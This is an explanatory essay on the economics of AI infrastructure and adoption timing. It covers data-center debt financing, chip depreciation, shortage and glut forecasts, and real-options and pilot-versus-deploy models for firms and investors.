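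Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI's growth. Lenders had put up nearly $50 billion, including $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, for a project that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. This is good evidence that money was available at the time, but it doesn't show how much larger the arrangement can grow. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by the end of 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to offer lenders the same protection. Broadcom has since agreed to cover losses on another chip lease, worth $63 billion.

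Guarantees like these also spread risk less widely than they seem to. If demand for AI disappointed, Anthropic would be more likely to default, used chips would sell for less, and Broadcom would lose orders from its other customers, all at the same time. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so this money could also disappear just when Anthropic needed it.

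People outside the industry could lose money too. Banks, insurers and private credit funds provide much of the debt. Households may also have to pay for power lines that utilities build for data centers that later close or never open.

### Tighter credit

Some borrowing terms looked tougher by the autumn of 2026. The $42 billion of Broadcom notes that Rijo describes carry 9 percent interest, against 8.5 percent for the riskiest part of the deal that Epoch AI studied. Anthropic doesn't have to pay the interest on the notes in cash as it falls due. The interest compounds instead, so the debt would grow to almost $65 billion if the full $42 billion remained outstanding for five years. The two deals are too different for half a percentage point to show much, and Anthropic was not short of money, having just raised $81.3 billion from shareholders. Smaller companies may have found it harder to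 borrow.

Higher interest rates alone would not stop many chip purchases. Raising the rate on a five-year loan from 5.75 to 8.5 percent increases the yearly payment by less than 8 percent, because most of each payment repays principal. On a 20-year loan, which is closer to how investors finance buildings, an equal rise from 7.75 to 10.5 percent increases the payment by more than 20 percent. A complete halt in lending would be much more dangerous, because a company like OpenAI needs new money every quarter.

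### Cloud companies and the life of a chip

The large cloud companies own most of the data centers, and their other businesses make it easier for them to survive a mistake. In February Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). By October observers expected those three and Microsoft to spend roughly $750 billion in total (MacCarthy, 2026, *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*).

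That money pays for assets that don't last long. Judging by the deals Epoch AI studied, chips and their equipment account for roughly three-quarters of the cost of a data center. The cloud companies generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. Skeptics such as the investor Michael Burry argue that AI chips lose most of their value in two or three years, because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. A company that spends $60 billion on chips records an expense of $10 billion a year if it spreads the cost over six years, but $20 billion a year over three, which would make its present profits much smaller.

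How long a chip stays useful depends on demand for computing, not on accounting rules. During a shortage, people will pay to use old chips, which supports the cloud companies' longer estimates of chip life. In a glut, an old chip may not earn enough to cover the cost of its electricity, so those estimates could prove too long when the companies most depend on them.

A delay in demand costs more when chips have short useful lives. Suppose a chip lasts five years and the rent it can earn falls by 30 percent each year. If customers arrive a year late, the owner loses 36 percent of what the chip could have earned over its life. If they arrive two years late, the owner loses 61 percent.

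### A shortage now and perhaps a glut later

Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. They see this as the main difference from past building booms, three-quarters of which ended in a bust. In their view, those builders expanded ahead of demand from paying customers, which AI companies so far have not done.

The data centers on order are a harder test. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue would have to grow 64 percent a year to cover the cost of those that companies have committed to for the next two years. After two years at that rate, revenue would be about 2.7 times what it is today and would just cover a yearly cost nearly four times today's. If revenue grew 40 percent a year, it would cover only about 73 percent of that cost. If it doubled every year, it would cover almost 150 percent. Companies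 could also cancel chips that suppliers haven't delivered, which would reduce the growth needed.

Growth of 64 percent a year looks modest beside Anthropic's, but it is far more than OpenAI would achieve if it kept growing as it did in the autumn. The 143 percent figure may also make the industry look healthier than it is. If AI infrastructure revenue includes AI companies' payments to cloud companies for compute, some of it comes from investors rather than from people who use AI. The investor money that covers OpenAI's losses, for example, becomes revenue for cloud companies. The estimate would be more reassuring if it counted only money from final customers.

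MacCarthy accepts that there is a shortage but expects a glut to follow. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that global demand for data center capacity will be about 56 gigawatts in 2027 and 86 gigawatts in 2028, while new facilities will provide 51 and 68 gigawatts. He argues that investors are repeating what happened with railways and internet cables, that the excess will be large enough to damage the whole economy, and that American regulators have no means of preventing it.

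Those forecasts don't support a glut before 2029, and MacCarthy gives no date for one. Some of his other evidence also suggests that supply will fall short. Texas and New York have halted new data centers, and companies canceled $260 billion of projects in 2026. But a shortage makes demand look larger than it is. Developers have asked several utilities to power the same data center, and an AI company that fears running out may reserve compute it doesn't need.

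The 18-gigawatt shortage in Morgan Stanley's figures for 2028 would disappear if demand were just 21 percent lower than forecast. If demand arrived a year late while construction stayed on schedule, companies would want 56 gigawatts that year and get 68, a surplus of 12.

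## How to act when the date is uncertain

The newsvendor rule helps a company decide how much to buy when it has to order now. But most firms that might adopt AI, and most investors, can delay at least part of their decision. If they can't get their money back and would learn something useful by waiting, then waiting can be worth more than investing now, even when the investment already looks profitable.

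### Why a profitable investment may be worth delaying

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and then makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. The factory can't be resold. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

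If the firm builds now, it sells one widget immediately and expects an average of $100 a year after that. At 10 percent interest those sales are worth $1,100, so the expected profit is $300. If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. The firm has a 50 percent chance of making that profit a year from now, so waiting is worth 0.5 × $850 ÷ 1.1, or $386.

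Waiting is worth $86 more than building now because the firm avoids owning an $800 factory that would be worth only $550 if the price fell. This $86 is the option value. But the firm loses a year's sale by waiting, so it would do better to build now if the factory cost less than $642 or the chance of a price rise were above 88 percent.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out the rule for a project whose value keeps changing at random. If the project costs *I*, the firm should invest when its value reaches

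*V\* = I × β/(β − 1)*

Here *β* is the root greater than 1 of *½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − c)β − r = 0*, where *σ* is the yearly volatility of the project's value, *r* is the interest rate and *c* is the yearly cost of delay (such as lost income) as a share of that value. Greater volatility brings *β* closer to 1, which raises the hurdle. The table sets both *r* and *c* at 4 percent, as Pindyck does.

| Yearly volatility of the project's value | Invest when value reaches |
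|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 times cost |
| 20% | 2.0 times cost |
| 30% | 2.8 times cost |
| 40% | 3.7 times cost |

A higher cost of delay lowers the hurdle. At 20 percent volatility, raising *c* from 4 to 8 percent lowers it from 2.0 to 1.4 times the cost of the investment. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, compare the choice of hurdle to setting a price. A shop that charges more earns more on each sale but sells less. Likewise, an investor who sets a higher hurdle makes a larger profit but waits longer for it.

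The hurdle doesn't have to be exact, which helps because nobody knows the volatility of a new product's value. For a project that would only just break even today, with 20 percent volatility, McDonald and Siegel's formula gives the best results when the investor waits until value is twice cost. An investor who waits for 1.5 or 3 times cost still gets 89 percent of the best possible value, but one who invests as soon as value exceeds cost by a tenth gets only a third of it.

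In the mid-1980s, oil companies behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Oil prices fell but became harder to predict. Pindyck reports that the companies paid more than ever for offshore drilling rights, which are options to develop a field later, but spent less on developing new fields.

### Whether to deploy, pilot or wait

A firm can also run a small trial. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares that choice with full deployment and with waiting. His model has two dates, and AI improves by an uncertain amount between them. At each date, a firm that uses AI gains

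*A × k × m*

where *m* is the quality of the AI on the market, *k* is the firm's own skill at using it and *A* is the importance of the work. Skill includes usable data, suitable procedures and staff who can recognize bad output. A firm can't get it just by waiting for a better model.

Deploying now has a large cost that the firm can't recover. The firm benefits both now and at the later date and gains some skill, but its system captures only part of the later improvement in AI because the firm designed it around today's model. A pilot costs much less and adds to the firm's skill, but has no other immediate benefit. Waiting costs nothing but adds no skill. A firm that pilots or waits later sees how good AI has become and deploys only if that would pay.

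In Tewari's numerical example, AI quality starts at 1 and the firm's skill at 0.8. Deployment costs 2 and raises skill to 1.0, while a pilot costs 0.12 and raises it to 1.2. The table shows the value of each choice in the same units.

| Expected later quality of AI | Share of improvement a deployed system captures | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
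| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Deploying now is better than waiting if the system can capture enough of the later improvement. The required share rises from 48 percent at an expected quality of 1.8 to 73 percent at 2.4, so faster progress can be a reason to put off full deployment, which Tewari calls the "AI waiting paradox". Higher expected quality doesn't always raise the required share, though. It is lower at 1.8 than at 1.4, where it is about 66 percent.

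A pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than it adds to the expected value of the later decision. In the second row, the firm could pay up to 0.22 for the pilot. Waiting is better when AI probably won't improve enough to justify deployment, or when the firm would learn little of lasting use from a pilot. If AI's progress becomes more uncertain but the average stays the same, piloting and waiting both become more valuable. The value of deploying now doesn't change, because a firm that has already deployed is exposed to the bad outcomes as well as the good ones.

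The example favors pilots by assuming that the firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from deployment, at 6 percent of the cost, although real use usually exposes problems that a trial misses. If the firm learned only as much from the pilot as from deployment, the pilot's value in the second row would be −0.045 and the firm should wait.

Tewari acknowledges that the model leaves out limits on borrowing, the cost of making a system easy to upgrade, and the unevenness of AI's abilities. The model also treats competition as a fixed penalty for delay. It ends at the second date, when the firm has no better AI to wait for, but a real firm would face every year the same temptation to wait. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Tewari works for an investment firm that specializes in AI.

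Some evidence suggests that firms do wait. Tewari cites a finding by Gandhi and colleagues that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a popular AI assistant appeared in late 2022. Those firms may have been waiting to see what AI could do, but some may only have feared that it would hurt their business.

### The case against waiting

A rival may take the market while a firm waits. In the widget example, suppose that building first would keep the rival out, but that it would otherwise enter within the year with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) × $386, which is less than $300 once *p* exceeds about 22 percent. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of losing the opportunity has the same effect as a higher interest rate. At 20 percent volatility, a 10 percent yearly risk would lower the hurdle from 2.0 to about 1.5 times cost.

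This argument works only if being first protects the firm, and it often didn't protect the pioneers that Golder and Tellis studied. Competition also doesn't always make firms hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) repeats the economist Helen Weeds's comparison of competing firms to marathon runners, who hold back together until the course ahead is clear.

The same paper argues that rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence may not wait even if a failure would ruin everyone. A developer that holds back still suffers the disaster if its rival's system fails, and loses power if the rival's system succeeds, so a worse disaster doesn't make waiting more attractive. But this reasoning assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. If holding back made the rival more likely to do the same, or gave it time to make its system safer, a worse disaster would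 be a stronger reason to wait.

Waiting also fails when people can learn what they need to know only by doing the work. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives the example of a project that pays $2.80 when finished. The first stage costs $1 and has an even chance of completing the project. Otherwise, a second stage costing $4 is necessary. The expected total cost is $3, so the project seems to lose 20 cents. But the firm can stop if the second stage proves necessary. It is then spending $1 for an even chance of $2.80, an expected gain of 40 cents, so it should start.

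Pindyck contrasts this with a project that pays $3.20 and costs $3 now, but next year is equally likely to cost $2 or $4. Ignoring interest, starting now earns 20 cents. The firm will see the new cost whether or not it starts, so it can wait and start only if the cost falls. That gives it an even chance of earning $1.20, which is worth 60 cents on average.

AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Compute prices and new models will change regardless of what a particular firm does, so the firm can learn about them by waiting. But it has to use AI to find out how long its staff need to check the output.

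The widget example changes in the same way if the firm can learn next year's price only by selling widgets. Waiting without selling any would then be worth $273, so building now would be better. A small trial that revealed the price before the firm built the factory would be better still if it cost less than $86.

### Retrying ideas that failed

In *Timing Technology*, Branwen suggests that society and investors treat failed ideas as candidates to try again. He bases this on Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It picks each option with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the best. An option that keeps failing gets fewer tries, but its chance of being picked never falls to zero.

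Suppose a fund backs one start-up at a time, based on one of two ideas that cost the same and would pay the same. The first idea has succeeded once in four tries, and the second has failed in all three of its tries. If the fund began by treating every success rate as equally likely, there is a 28 percent chance that the second idea is the better one. A fund that always backed the idea with the better record would never find out whether it is. Thompson sampling backs each idea with the probability that it is the better one, so it would choose the second idea 28 percent of the time, or 8 percent if that idea had failed ten times out of ten.

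Old failures are weaker evidence once conditions have changed. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that the standard method gradually stops exploring, while a version for changing conditions gives old evidence less weight over time and keeps testing alternatives. If the second idea's binding constraint has eased enough that ten old failures should count as five, its share rises from 8 to 18 percent.

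Branwen proposes that a venture capital firm keep a list of attractive ideas that have failed and retry them at growing intervals, such as 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 years. This limits the losses on an idea that will never work, but the right moment can easily fall between attempts. If the firm had started counting from Webvan's bankruptcy in 2001, it would have retried online groceries around 2004, 2009 and 2019, while Instacart started in 2012. Branwen also suggests retrying whenever computing costs fall tenfold or the relevant market doubles. For online groceries, the spread of smartphones would have been a better signal than the date or the price of computing.

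The method also needs independent trials. Branwen doubts that so many green energy start-ups were necessary. Ten companies that fail together because batteries are too expensive should count as roughly one failed trial. A fund would have to guess the chance that a failed idea will revive, because nobody has measured how often that happens.

### Who should make the risky attempts?

Branwen points out that attempts useful to society are often bad bets for the people who make them. In *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025) studied about 180,000 founders of American companies with venture capital. When their companies were sold, listed or closed, 84 percent of the founders got nothing for their shares, while the top 2 percent got 80 percent of the total value. On average, the shares brought founders the equivalent of an extra $460,000 a year after tax. But Azevedo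 and colleagues calculate that a moderately cautious person would give up only about $60,000 a year in salary for that gamble.

Even successful innovators keep little of the value they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* describes an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American business since the Second World War have captured about 2.2 percent of the total benefit. If a $5 million venture has a 1 percent chance of creating $10 billion of benefits, society can expect $100 million from it, but at Nordhaus's rate its backers can expect only $2.2 million, so they should refuse to fund it. The 2.2 percent is an average, and a start-up that dominates its market may keep far more.

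Branwen concludes that rapid progress depends on people who are irrationally optimistic about their own chances. That may describe the past, but it is a wasteful way to organize research. A large fund or a government can spread the risk over many attempts, and a government can also count the benefits to everyone else. Branwen mentions awarding some research grants by lottery, which would give unpopular ideas a chance without anyone having to ruin themselves.

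### What should trigger the next commitment

A firm that wants to use AI should first test it on a sample of the firm's own work and record the accepted-output cost. It should time its staff rather than ask them to estimate, because participants' own estimates were wrong in METR's first trial. Tewari recommends deciding in advance which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot. He also advises firms to ask how much of what they learn in the pilot would still apply if they changed models. A firm can test this by switching models during the pilot and recording how much work it has to redo.

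For example, a firm does 20,000 tasks a year at $60 each, and an AI system that would last three years costs $240,000 to set up. At $56 per accepted output, the savings would only repay the setup cost. If the firm requires savings of at least 1.5 times that cost, it should deploy at $54 or less. Between $54 and $60, it should keep the sample and rerun it when a better model comes out. If review still takes as long as doing the work after the firm has tried two new models, it should end the pilot.

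A founder should track the missing input and keep fixed costs low until that input reaches the level set at the start. Until then, the company can sell to the few customers who already have what the product needs. It should expand once those customers keep using the product and each sale covers its own costs. Webvan expanded before its first warehouse had met those conditions. If the missing input arrives and customers still leave, the founder should stop.

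Investors can pay in stages, with each payment dependent on a result that settles the largest remaining doubt. That result might be a working prototype for a medical device, or the number of users who return to a website after three months. A fund with a list of failed ideas should record what each one lacked and look for a new founder when the missing piece becomes available. Government research funders can pay for prototypes that are too early to sell. They should continue funding if a prototype reveals an obstacle that someone can work on, as Babbage's might have done.

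Builders of power plants and data centers can't wait for certainty, because the equipment takes too long to arrive. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports lead times of five to seven years for new gas turbines, so one ordered now would arrive between late 2031 and late 2033. By then, many of the AI chips it was meant to power could be obsolete. Each new plant also lowers the price of electricity, which reduces what its owner earns from existing plants. The paper shows that building more can therefore be unprofitable even while demand is growing.

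PJM, which operates the largest American power grid, recently raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, mostly because of data centers. Its July 2026 auction attracted only about half a gigawatt of new supply for that year. A power developer can respond to such a gap by first paying for land, permits, a grid connection and a place in the queue for turbines. It should track how much electricity finished data centers use, because requests for power exaggerate demand. It should start construction when a customer signs a contract to pay for the capacity, used or not, for long enough to repay most of the plant's cost.
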